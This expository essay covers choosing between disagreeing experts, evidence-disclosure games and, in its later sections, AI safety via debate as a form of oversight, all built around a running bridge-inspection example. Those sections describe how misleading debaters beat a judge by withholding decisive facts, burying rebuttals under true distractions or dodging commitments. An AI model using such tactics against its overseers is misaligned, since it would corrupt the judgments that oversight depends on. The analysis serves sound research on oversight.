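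Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that dependent opinions can add something. He says that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of going by how many experts are on each side. He does find some truth in Goldman's principle, which he explains using the economics of information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another, and after a few similar choices the rest copy what they see and ignore what they know themselves. Ten engineers may then agree because eight of them copied the first two.

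A copied opinion can count as evidence if the person copying it first assessed the source. In an example that Barnett's *Belief Dependence* takes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a student in a logic exam considers whether a classmate is reliable, decides that she is, and copies her answer without checking it. An outsider who sees that the two answers match gains some evidence that the classmate is reliable. Similarly, an engineer who looked into Holt's past work before accepting Holt's conclusion has added some evidence, even without repeating the calculation. This is compatible with Goldman's formula, because such an engineer is more likely to agree with Holt if Holt is right.

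Barnett proposes that an extra opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the earlier opinion could have predicted it with certainty. This can happen even when the experts have never met. Suppose a thousand engineers put the same data into the same program, which is right 90 percent of the time, and all get "safe". Another engineer uses a different program that is also right 90 percent of the time, and gets "unsafe". If nobody can misuse either program, the official in effect has one opinion on each side and should consider the two answers equally likely. The official should therefore ask how the engineers reached their conclusions as well as how many agree.

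Goldman counts credentials as a form of agreement too, because the people who award them certify that someone has mastered the field's accepted methods and facts. Credentials can help the official reject an impostor, but they can't help him choose between Reyes and Holt if both are chartered engineers. *Expert authority and its assessment (2025)* adds that whether a person has authority on a particular question depends on how well founded their belief about it is. Reyes could be an excellent engineer and still have made a mistake about this crack.

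Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of analyses funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. These figures are a reason to give less weight to a favourable analysis that a company funded, though they don't prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may pay for analyses of the drugs they expect to do well. If a haulage firm is paying Reyes and nobody with an interest in closing the bridge is paying Holt, the official has some reason to prefer Holt. Often, though, both experts have something to gain. A bias that a whole profession shares is even harder for an outsider to notice.

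A judge may also learn something from an expert's change of mind. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, gives the example of Richard Muller, a physicist who had been sceptical about climate change and came to accept that humans were causing it. Bennington thinks such a change can give an expert's opinion extra weight if it seems to result from evidence rather than bias. An official would want to know whether Holt had at first thought the bridge was safe. But some experts change their minds to get attention, so the judge also needs to know something about their motives.

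Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check claims they couldn't judge when an expert made them, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. A driver who can't repair an engine can still tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right is unlikely to be guessing, especially when there were thousands of possible answers.

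An expert's record is less informative about bridge safety, because the usual question is whether a bridge is safe and the answer is nearly always yes. Suppose one bridge in a thousand fails within ten years of an inspection, and Reyes declared 200 bridges safe ten years ago, none of which has failed. Someone who called all 200 safe without looking would have had an 82 percent chance of the same record (0.999^200). Reyes's record would be much better evidence if he had correctly predicted how far particular cracks would grow. Goldman also concedes that novices can only occasionally find out the records of the experts in front of them, and that jurors have no opportunity to look.

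### "No Trespassing!"

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that philosophers should stop trying to give novices a method for choosing between experts. He agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are real signs of reliability, that people already use them, and that people can gain knowledge by trusting experts. But he denies that these signs can give novices independent grounds for their trust, or show that one novice is trusting well and another badly, as Goldman wants.

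He argues that a novice would need expertise to apply the signs properly in a persistent dispute. In a debate, he expects well-prepared speakers to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. To use agreement as evidence, a novice has to know whether the experts are independent enough. But scientists rely on each other constantly and for good reasons, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. A novice who asks other experts to rate the two rivals has to decide which raters to trust. Track records are often disputed too. Both sides may have impressive credentials, and both may have something to gain, since scientists also depend on grants and want prestige.

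Levy then compares the novice with an epistemic trespasser, a term he takes from earlier work for an expert in one field who settles a question in another by assessing the evidence personally instead of relying on the experts there. A virologist who decides whether lockdowns do more good than harm is an example. Philosophers generally treat trespassing as a reason to distrust the resulting judgment. Levy argues that novices who use Goldman's signs to settle an expert dispute do much the same thing with even less knowledge, so their judgments are at least as unreliable.

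Levy argues that, in practice, people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust a professor there, and someone who distrusts it may prefer an expert from a rival institution. Both use credentials in the same way, but they begin by trusting different institutions, so reminding them to check credentials won't help the one whose initial trust was misplaced. Levy would rather change people's environment so that the signs they rely on match experts' reliability more closely. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped buyers and sellers who no longer knew each other personally. For bridges, this might mean a licensing body that disciplined engineers for careless safety reports, so that an official who trusted a licence would usually be trusting the right person.

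Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is not always so bad, because trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser also needs a refined sense of when to defer and to whom. An official who is hearing about cracked girders for the first time is unlikely to have that sense.

Levy's argument is also about disputes that persist, such as those over climate change and vaccines. He suggests that if a track record were easy to read, people would already have used it to settle the dispute. That makes sense for a public argument that has lasted decades, but not for a disagreement that began last week. The official may be the first outsider to ask who is paying Reyes, and the answer might be easy to find and highly relevant.

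Levy himself notes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the person choosing can build on what the experts agree about. This favours debate. Suppose Reyes and Holt both accept that the girder is dangerous if the crack has grown by more than five millimetres in two years. The official can then compare the two inspection reports to see whether it grew that much, without needing to understand why that much growth is dangerous. A debate that gets the engineers to agree on a test turns an esoteric dispute into one that a novice can largely settle. This fails if both engineers are wrong about the five millimetres, or if Reyes refuses to accept any test that Holt might pass.

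Levy's point is harder to answer when the whole dispute stays esoteric. The official could reply that a likelihood ratio of 1.33 is still some evidence and that Goldman never promised certainty, but this reply requires knowing that the ratio is above 1. If coaching has made wrong experts better at answering than right ones, as Levy suspects it often has in public controversies, the same performance is evidence for the other side.

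The official could learn the ratio from test debates on questions with known answers, by counting how often the better performer was right. This wouldn't require engineering knowledge, but the official would have to trust the people who ran the tests, which Levy could fairly call another case of extending trust. The figure would apply to the bridge only if the debaters in the tests were about as knowledgeable and well coached as Reyes and Holt.

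## Do rival advocates bring out all the relevant facts?

The official's job would be easier if neither engineer could lie. Suppose Reyes and Holt can argue only by showing test results, and the official can recognise a forgery. Each engineer can still withhold results that hurt their case. Many experts are in roughly this position. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the examples of an academic who would never fabricate results but may present them selectively, and a lobbyist who hides an unfavourable analysis. Economists call evidence verifiable if an expert can show or withhold it but can't forge it.

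### What silence gives away

Suppose Reyes is the only adviser. A laboratory has graded the girder on a scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), and Reyes has the certificate. Before the test, all five grades were equally likely. Reyes wants the girder to look as sound as possible. If Reyes doesn't mention the certificate, a trusting official will assume the girder is average, or grade 3.

Reyes should therefore show a grade of 1 or 2, because either is better than what the official would otherwise assume. But an official who realises this will conclude from silence that the grade is 3, 4 or 5, which averages 4. Now Reyes should show a 3 as well. Silence then means 4 or 5, which averages 4.5, so Reyes should also show a 4. The official can then treat silence as proof of a 5, and so learns the whole truth from one biased expert, without any opponent. Economists call this unravelling,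 and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed it in 1981.

Unravelling works only if the official knows that the certificate exists, that Reyes has it and which decision Reyes wants. Reyes must also lose nothing by showing it. Buyers often know much less about a seller than the official must know about Reyes. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost, counting the purchase price and fuel. A buyer who knew little about furnaces might not notice if the chart left out repair bills.

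### When a rival helps

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the issues and the parties' preferences. The official who sees through Reyes's silence is an example. If the decision maker lacks that knowledge or doesn't think strategically, competition generally isn't enough.

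Suppose two salesmen are competing to replace an old furnace that a cheap repair would keep going for years. Each will point out the faults of the other's model, but neither will mention the repair. A buyer who takes their evidence at face value will learn a lot about new furnaces but still make the wrong decision. In cases like this, Milgrom and Roberts think the buyer needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

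Opponents are more useful when their interests conflict more sharply. Holt wants the bridge closed and Reyes wants it open, so whenever the official is about to make the wrong decision, one of them would prefer the right one. If that engineer has all the evidence and time to show it, the official will decide correctly without wondering what anyone is hiding. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also work this way when the decision maker is trying to benefit the parties themselves. For example, if a parent is about to choose a holiday that both children would hate, one of them will probably say so.

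Opposed interests can also make up for weak proof. Suppose no test can establish exactly how much the crack has grown, but for every wrong figure, some test can rule it out. As the only adviser, Reyes could name a reassuring figure and withhold the test that disproves it. With Holt present, the official can ask Reyes for a figure, accept it unless Holt disproves it, and close the bridge if Holt does. A false figure no longer helps Reyes, and Holt can't disprove a true one. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that surprisingly little proof is enough if the decision maker knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences, because someone will then always have an incentive to correct a mistaken conclusion.

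### Experts who may have nothing to show

The official may not know what the engineers know. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant must pay a plaintiff. Both sides can submit verifiable evidence, but the arbitrator can't verify how much each side knows. A side that stays silent may be hiding bad news or may have no news, so Shin concludes that the unravelling argument "has no force".

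*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US Attorney General, to illustrate the problem. In 2007, he told senators he couldn't remember much about the dismissal of several federal prosecutors. Ten years later, his motives were still unclear.

Suppose the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each engineer independently has a 60 percent chance of having seen a decisive test. Reyes will show a result only if it is "safe", and Holt will show one only if it is "unsafe". If Reyes is the only adviser and shows nothing, the bridge has a 71 percent chance of being unsafe (0.5 ÷ 0.7). A sceptical official will therefore close the bridge, while a trusting one will think silence means nothing and toss a coin. The table shows how often each official will be right overall.

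| | Reyes alone | Reyes and Holt |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting official** | 65% | 80% |
| **Sceptical official** | 80% | 80% |

Adding Holt makes the trusting official as accurate as the sceptical one, but doesn't make the sceptical one more accurate. If one engineer is better informed, the sceptical official still does no better by hearing both than by hearing only that engineer. For example, if Holt had a 90 percent chance of having seen the test, the sceptical official would be right 95 percent of the time with both engineers or with Holt alone. Silence from both would then suggest that the bridge was safe, so Shin's model bears on who should have the burden of proof.

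Experts also choose what to investigate. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models an adviser who investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport the findings. The listener ends up taking the most sceptical possible view of the adviser's claims and learns everything the adviser discovered, but can't learn anything the adviser never looked for.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that making experts rivals can be a good way to get them to look for evidence. They consider a decision maker who can't observe how hard the experts work and can reward them only according to the final decision. Suppose the official can close the bridge, leave it open or compromise by setting a weight limit. One engineer is supposed to look for evidence on both sides, and the search on each side succeeds half the time. If the engineer finds evidence on both sides or on neither,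 the official compromises.

Paying the engineer for a compromise would reward doing nothing. Paying for a firm decision, either to close the bridge or to leave it open, would give an honest engineer no reason to search on both sides. Searching on one side leads to a firm decision half the time, and so does searching on both, because half the time the evidence turns up on exactly one side. A dishonest engineer could raise that to 75 percent by searching on both sides and hiding one of the findings when they conflict.

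With two engineers, the official can pay Holt only if the bridge closes and Reyes only if it stays fully open. Both then have a reason to search for evidence, but also to hide whatever they find that favours the other side. The official gets more effort from them but has to rely on each to find what the other is hiding.

### Eleven test results

Two fully informed opponents may still leave the official unable to decide between them if they have too little time. Suppose Reyes and Holt have the same eleven test results. Seven favour Holt's view that the girder is unsafe, four favour Reyes's view that it is safe, and the official wants to follow the majority. If each engineer may show three results, the official will see three genuine results on each side and won't be able to tell which side has the majority. If each may show five, Holt will show five but Reyes will have only four to show. An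 official who knows there were eleven tests can then work out that the remaining two also favour Holt.

Whether five is enough depends on how the results are split. If six results favour Holt and five favour Reyes, each can show five, and the official again can't tell who has more. The table assumes that each result was equally likely to favour either engineer, and that the official tosses a coin when both reach the limit.

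| Results each engineer may show | How often one engineer runs out | Official's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 53% |
| 4 | 23% | 61% |
| 5 | 55% | 77% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

With a limit of six, the official doesn't need both engineers. Holt can show six unfavourable results only if most of the eleven are unfavourable, so the official could ask Holt alone to show six.

When there is less time, the official can do better by being choosy about which results count. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) analyses a case with five results, each of which supports one side or the other. The listener wants to side with the majority of the results but has time to see only two in total. Speakers can show only results that support their own side. There are 32 possible combinations of results, and Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that leads to a mistake in the fewest of them.

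Suppose the five results come from numbered points along the girder, and only Holt speaks. If Holt wins by showing any two unfavourable results, the official is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those where exactly two results are unfavourable. The official makes only four mistakes if Holt must instead show two unfavourable results from points 1, 2 and 3, or unfavourable results from both 4 and 5. Holt can always do this with three unfavourable results, but often can't with only two. If both engineers speak, each showing one result at the same time, the official makes five mistakes even under the best rule, so adding an opponent can lead to more mistakes.

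The best of all the rules leads to three mistakes. It requires Holt to show one result and then lets Reyes answer with one, but Reyes wins only with certain answers.

| Holt shows a result from | Reyes wins only with a result from |
|---|---|
| Point 1 | Point 2 |
| Point 2 | Point 3 or 5 |
| Point 3 | Point 4 |
| Point 4 | Point 2 or 5 |
| Point 5 | Point 1 or 4 |

If Holt shows point 1 and Reyes answers with point 3, Holt wins. If Holt shows point 3 and Reyes answers with point 1, Holt also wins. These rulings are consistent, even though all five results are equally informative, because the official is using the reply to test whether Reyes has a particular result. Almost any debater could find some favourable result to show, so the official would learn much less if Reyes could choose freely.

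People seem to have similar intuitions about counterarguments. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, after an opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in one of four cities. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the nearest, and no more than 21 percent chose any other city. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 percent of another 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this may not be a fallacy, because a good rule can make the strength of a reply depend on the argument it answers. They don't claim that ordinary judges use the best rules, and few officials would think of the table above.

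An official with only one adviser can also ask for stronger evidence than the conclusion seems to require. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) describes a speaker who wants to prove that their average performance on two tasks was better than the population's, but can show only one result. If the listener accepts any result better than half the population's, the speaker will show the better of the two and the listener will be wrong a quarter of the time. Requiring a result better than two thirds of the population's reduces this to a sixth.

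None of these rules would help if the engineers had no evidence to show. In the examples above, the state of the girder affects the debate because it determines which results each engineer can show. Without evidence, Reyes and Holt could say the same things whether or not the bridge was safe, and each would want the same decision either way, so the official would be just as likely to close a safe bridge as an unsafe one. Economists use the term cheap talk for unverifiable statements that a speaker loses nothing by making. In the literature that Crawford and Sobel began in 1982, cheap talk can convey some information when the speaker and the listener partly want the same outcome, which isn't the case for an engineer who wants the bridge closed whatever its condition.

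### Feature debate

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) apply similar ideas to AI systems. In their model, feature debate, the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is the value of some function *f* of those features, also between 0 and 1. For the bridge, the features might be measurements and *f* the probability that the girder will fail.

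Both debaters know every feature. They choose their answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, at the same time, and then take turns revealing one feature each until both have revealed *N*. Lying doesn't pay, because the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can check one feature per debate. The judge knows how common different kinds of world are, and uses the revealed features to calculate an expected value for *f*, written *f̂*. The first debater's score is

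|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|

and the second debater's score is the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate therefore wins. The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of *f*. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the error is zero in every possible world whenever the debaters are in equilibrium. Their judge calculates perfectly but is not sceptical, because the estimate ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing which features to reveal.

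If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. But if it depends on just one more, the error in the worst possible world can be as large as 1, the maximum. For some questions, the average error across all worlds is one half.

Some questions are unfair to the honest debater because proving the right answer takes more facts than a debater may reveal. Suppose an old bridge is safe only if all 11 of its bolts are sound, and each debater may reveal 10 features. All the bolts are sound, but the honest debater can show only 10 of them, and the opponent reveals only irrelevant features, such as the paint. If sound bolts are rare on old bridges, the judge will expect the last bolt to be faulty and wrongly conclude that the bridge is unsafe. The opponent could have settled the question by revealing that bolt, but wins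 by leaving it out.

Debates can also be unstable. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features have the value 1, and the judge thinks each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge's estimate will stay at one half until the last relevant feature comes out. If 1s are normally rare but this world has many, the judge will confidently expect no more after each one and switch to the opposite answer whenever another appears. The last speaker then has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest using this as a warning sign, since a debate is probably far from truth-promoting if reversing the speaking order substantially changes its result.

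Misleading debaters can also waste time with true facts. Reyes might reveal that the inspector's gauge had failed a calibration test, which would make Holt's measurements look worthless. Holt would then have to show that the inspector had corrected for the fault. If that took five facts, Holt would need five turns to answer Reyes's one. Unlike a debater who makes many false claims, Reyes couldn't lose for dishonesty, because everything Reyes revealed was true.

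Debate works better when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the right answer. Each then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so both debaters do best by showing their strongest evidence. In terms of logarithms, the judge's final log-odds are

starting log-odds + strength of one side's best *N* arguments − strength of the other side's best *N*.

The judge's mistake comes entirely from the results each side didn't have time to show. Suppose each of the eleven test results doubles the odds for the side it supports. Together they give odds of 2⁷ to 2⁴, or 8 to 1, that the bridge is unsafe, a probability of 89 percent. After three results from each side, the odds are still even. After five of Holt's and all four of Reyes's, they are 2 to 1, or 67 percent, because the judge in this model doesn't ask why Reyes had no fifth result. A sceptical official who knew there were eleven tests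 would reach 89 percent from the same nine results.

If both debaters start with their strongest evidence, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose Holt is ahead by 50 to 1, Reyes's last argument only doubled the odds, and each of them has three turns left. Reyes can improve the odds by a factor of at most eight (2³), so the judge already knows that Holt will win.

Kovařík and Carey also get good results when the judge knows that some features matter much less than others. In this version, each feature can matter only half as much as the one before it, and each argument reveals a single binary digit of a feature. The error is then at most

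*L* ÷ 2^⌊√*N*⌋,

where *L* limits how quickly the answer can change with the features, and the brackets mean rounding down. If *L* is 1, the error is at most 0.0625 after 16 arguments from each side and about 0.001 after 100. A decision maker can't choose to have a question like this, however, and Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates resemble their easier cases.

Feature debate leaves out broader claims, like Alice's claim about the cat's eye. Such claims may let debaters settle a question even when the full argument is too long to show the judge, and Kovařík and Carey think they are probably critical to debate's success. Kovařík and Carey also warn against changing the rules to reward both debaters when both answers look good, because the debaters would no longer be opponents and could do well by keeping quiet about each other's mistakes.

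### Choosing what the judge sees

Feature debate was modeled on Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. Their judge identified only 48.2 percent of the digits from four random pixels, and did better when the debaters chose the pixels. But this doesn't show that the judge needed two opposing debaters, since a single adviser might also have chosen pixels that were more useful than random ones.

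A 2026 version of the experiment tested this with images of digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles. The judge, a small image classifier, saw 4 of the 36 squares in each image. A single adviser named a category and chose all four squares to support it. In the debates, an opponent chose two of the four to undermine the first player's claim. The players were programs that searched for the best moves against the judge. They could name any category, so the adviser named a wrong one only when it was the easiest to make convincing. In the usual single-adviser condition, advisers can't choose which answer to argue for.

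The judge had learned to classify images from random squares, and at first the experimenters didn't let it adapt to the players. The table shows how often the adviser or the first debater named the correct category. The last column shows how often the judge would have been right without any players if it had averaged its estimates over every possible choice of four squares. In the altered images, average patterns of brightness no longer revealed the category.

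| Images | Single adviser | Debate | Average over all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, altered | 72.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Clothing, altered | 50.6% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.4% |

Debate beat the single adviser on every set of images, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. But it did only about as well as averaging, which involves no argument. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first player away from unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge.

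The experimenters then trained judges on the squares the players actually chose, so that they could learn how the players behaved. These judges also saw which categories the players named. The advantage of debate almost disappeared. On digits, the single adviser was right 94.4 percent of the time and the first player in the best form of debate 94.1 percent. On altered clothing, debate was slightly ahead, by 76.2 to 75.5 percent. The trained judges had mostly learned to believe the category the first player named, but they still penalised false claims often enough that the correct category was usually the best choice.

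This fits Milgrom and Roberts's analysis. An opponent helps a judge who takes selected evidence at face value, but is much less help to one who has learned how interested parties select it. Unlike a human debater, though, the opponent in this experiment couldn't explain why a square was misleading. As a minimal substitute for arguments, the experimenters let players attach one of two symbols to each square they revealed. Accuracy hardly changed, and the first player mostly used the symbols to repeat the category it had already named.

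## How can a judge settle a long argument by checking one step?

In feature debate, the judge can go wrong when the answer depends on more facts than the debaters have time to reveal. Long calculations raise a similar problem. If Reyes's calculation runs to a thousand lines, the official can't check them all by Friday, even if each line is simple. But Reyes could commit to every line in writing and let Holt point to one as wrong. The official could then settle the dispute by checking only that line.

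### One wrong line

Suppose both engineers accept an invented rule that the crack grows every three months by a tenth of its length, rounded down to a whole millimetre. They also agree that the girder is in danger once the crack reaches 60 millimetres. The crack is now 31 millimetres long, and they disagree about how long it will be in two years. Reyes writes down the whole calculation.

| Months from now | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
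|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reyes's figures** | 31 | 34 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 45 | 49 | 53 | 58 |
| **Correct figures** | 31 | 34 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 57 | 62 |

Holt points to month 15. The official looks at that figure and the one before it. A tenth of 44, rounded down, is 4, so the crack should be 48 millimetres long, not 45. Reyes loses, and the official never has to look at the other seven figures.

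Reyes's last four figures are all wrong, but only the one for month 15 breaks the rule. If Holt had pointed to month 24, the official would have found that 53 plus 5 is 58 and decided for Reyes. Holt therefore has to know where the mistake is, not just that the answer is wrong.

A debater who can find the mistake will always win. Reyes's first figure is right, because the official can read it in the inspection report, and the last is wrong, so there must be a first wrong figure. The figure before it is right, so that line must break the rule. If all of Reyes's figures were correct, every line would follow the rule and Holt would have no broken line to point to. The same reasoning works for a million lines.

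Irving and colleagues describe a version in which nobody has to write out the whole calculation. Reyes claims the crack will be 58 millimetres long in month 24 and gives only the halfway figure, 44 in month 12. Holt says the second half is wrong. Reyes gives the halfway figure for that half, 49 in month 18, and Holt disputes the step from 44 to 49. Reyes now needs a figure for month 15, but no figure makes both steps right. With 45, the step from 44 is wrong, and with 48, the step to 49 is wrong.

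Holt made three choices to find one wrong step among eight. Each further choice doubles the number of steps the debaters can handle, so twenty choices are enough for a million steps. Irving and colleagues apply the method to counting the prime numbers below a huge limit. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. They repeat this within the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, but the debate takes only about 100 rounds.

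### Taking turns down a tree

Many arguments branch instead of running in a line. Suppose everyone accepts the following conditions:

- The bridge is safe if the girder can carry its load *and* the supports are sound.
- The girder can carry its load if the crack hasn't grown *or* a steel plate is reinforcing it.
- A plate is reinforcing the crack if it covers the crack *and* has all its bolts.

Reyes says that the bridge is safe, and the engineers break that claim into smaller and smaller ones. Every part of an "and" claim has to be true, so Holt chooses which part to attack. An "or" claim needs only one true part, so Reyes chooses which part to defend. They stop when they reach a fact that the official can check.

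Suppose the crack has grown and the plate has lost two bolts. Holt starts by challenging the claim about the girder. If Reyes replies that the crack hasn't grown, the official compares the inspection reports and sees that it has. If Reyes relies on the plate, Holt challenges the claim about the bolts, and the official counts them in a photograph. Holt wins either way, and nobody has to discuss the supports.

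Holt can always win because a false claim always leads to another false claim. If an "and" claim is false, at least one of its parts is false, and Holt can choose that part. If an "or" claim is false, all its parts are false, so Reyes must choose a false one. If the bridge were safe, Reyes would have the advantage, because every part of a true "and" claim is true, and a true "or" claim has at least one true part for Reyes to choose.

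On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes compared this to one debater holding a tree in their head while the other walks down it, looking for a leaf with a flaw. If the walk ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident about the whole tree, provided the second debater wanted to find a flaw and was able to. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about Go. An amateur can't evaluate two professionals' moves, but can watch them play and see who wins.

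### How hard a question can debate settle?

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A calculation counts as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve this fast. The class NP contains those where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer, even if finding that evidence takes far longer. For example, a delivery route that visits 200 towns in under 3,000 kilometres may be hard to find but is easy to check. A single adviser is enough to prove that such a route exists, because the adviser can show it.

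An opponent makes it possible to settle harder questions. Suppose the official wants to know whether any repair plan would survive every possible pattern of traffic. Reyes can propose a plan, but can't show the official every pattern. Holt can look for a pattern that would break the plan, and the official can check that one. In symbols, Reyes is right if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that there is a plan *x* such that, for every pattern *y*, the judge's check *H* on the question *q* comes out in Reyes's favour. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a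 board game with a limit on the number of moves.

Memory matters because a computer could work out who should win by exploring every possible debate in turn. A debate with 100 yes-or-no moves can go about 10³⁰ ways, so this would take far too long in practice, but the computer would need to store only one debate at a time. Debates of this kind therefore can't settle anything outside PSPACE. The halving method shows why they can settle everything inside it. A calculation with limited memory may run for an enormous number of steps, but a debater can always write down its state at the halfway point.

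The mathematics is older than AI debate. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied imaginary computers that try many branches of a calculation at once. At some points at least one branch must succeed, and at others every branch must. They proved that the problems these machines can solve quickly are exactly those in PSPACE. In one of their proofs, the machine guesses the midpoint of a long calculation and then checks both halves. The blog post *Favorite Theorems* (2006) explains such a machine as a game between two players. One player chooses the branch wherever a single success is enough, and the other chooses wherever all must succeed.

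Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied games between competing advisers in 1997. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, a judge can use such games to decide exactly the problems in PSPACE if the advisers each speak once, at the same time. If the advisers take many turns, the judge can decide every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. These games can go further than open debate because the judge can question each adviser in private.

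All these results assume perfect players. Irving and colleagues don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, but they take the result as a reason to hope that debate will be limited by the debaters' ability, not the judge's.

### Reading 23 bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still decide correctly. They measure this in bits (single yes-or-no values) and call the smallest sufficient number the question's debate query complexity.

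They represent a calculation as a circuit made of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An "and" gate, for example, gives "yes" only if both its inputs are "yes". One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other writes down the number of a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's value and its two inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, the total is at most

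log₂(*s*) + 3.

For a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23. For a trillion gates, the judge reads 43.

The judge could also read every choice in the turn-taking game. This takes one bit more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path through it. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge would read 21 bits if the depth is 20 and 1,001 bits if the depth is 1,000. At the greater depth, checking a single gate is much less work for the judge, but it requires a debater to write down a million values, most of which the judge won't read.

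The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues applies the same method to the judge's work. After an ordinary debate, one debater writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and the other points to a wrong step. The judge checks only that step. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits.

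No method can do much better. A judge who reads ten bits, choosing where to look next after each one, can look in fewer than 1,024 (2¹⁰) different places across all possible debates. If any one of a million facts could change the answer, the judge must therefore read about 20 bits, because otherwise some facts could never affect the verdict. Letting the judge look in random places and be wrong up to a third of the time would save at most about three bits.

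Real judges would have to read more than this, because a sentence about steel contains far more than a gate does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether judges could read so little in debates between actual language models.

### What the proofs assume

The most demanding assumption is that the honest debater can find any flaw. Debaters with unlimited computing power always know which line is wrong. If Holt knew only that Reyes's conclusion was wrong, Holt would have to guess which line contained the error, and Reyes would usually win.

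The judge must also never misjudge a step. The outcome of the debate depends on the one step the judge checks, so an official who gets it wrong will make the wrong decision about the bridge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as correct by definition, so a rusted bolt is sound for the purposes of the proofs if the official would call it sound.

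The question also has to break down into steps that the judge can check. The crack calculation did because both engineers accepted the rule for how the crack grows. If they disputed the rule, they would need to break down the argument for it too.

The judge doesn't always have to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice names the first mistake, and the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small inference. Because she has to name the *first* mistake, she can't then reject one earlier statement after another. In the bridge debate, the official might be able to check such an inference without knowing what a Charpy test is. For example, if all the Charpy-tested plates came in the second delivery, and plate 7 is Charpy-tested, then plate 7 came in the second delivery. Irving and colleagues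 expect readers to doubt that real people could judge such debates reliably.

Finally, the debaters have to commit to claims with definite meanings. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, found this difficult when they held debates about tricky physics problems. Misleading debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The early debates didn't work reliably even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

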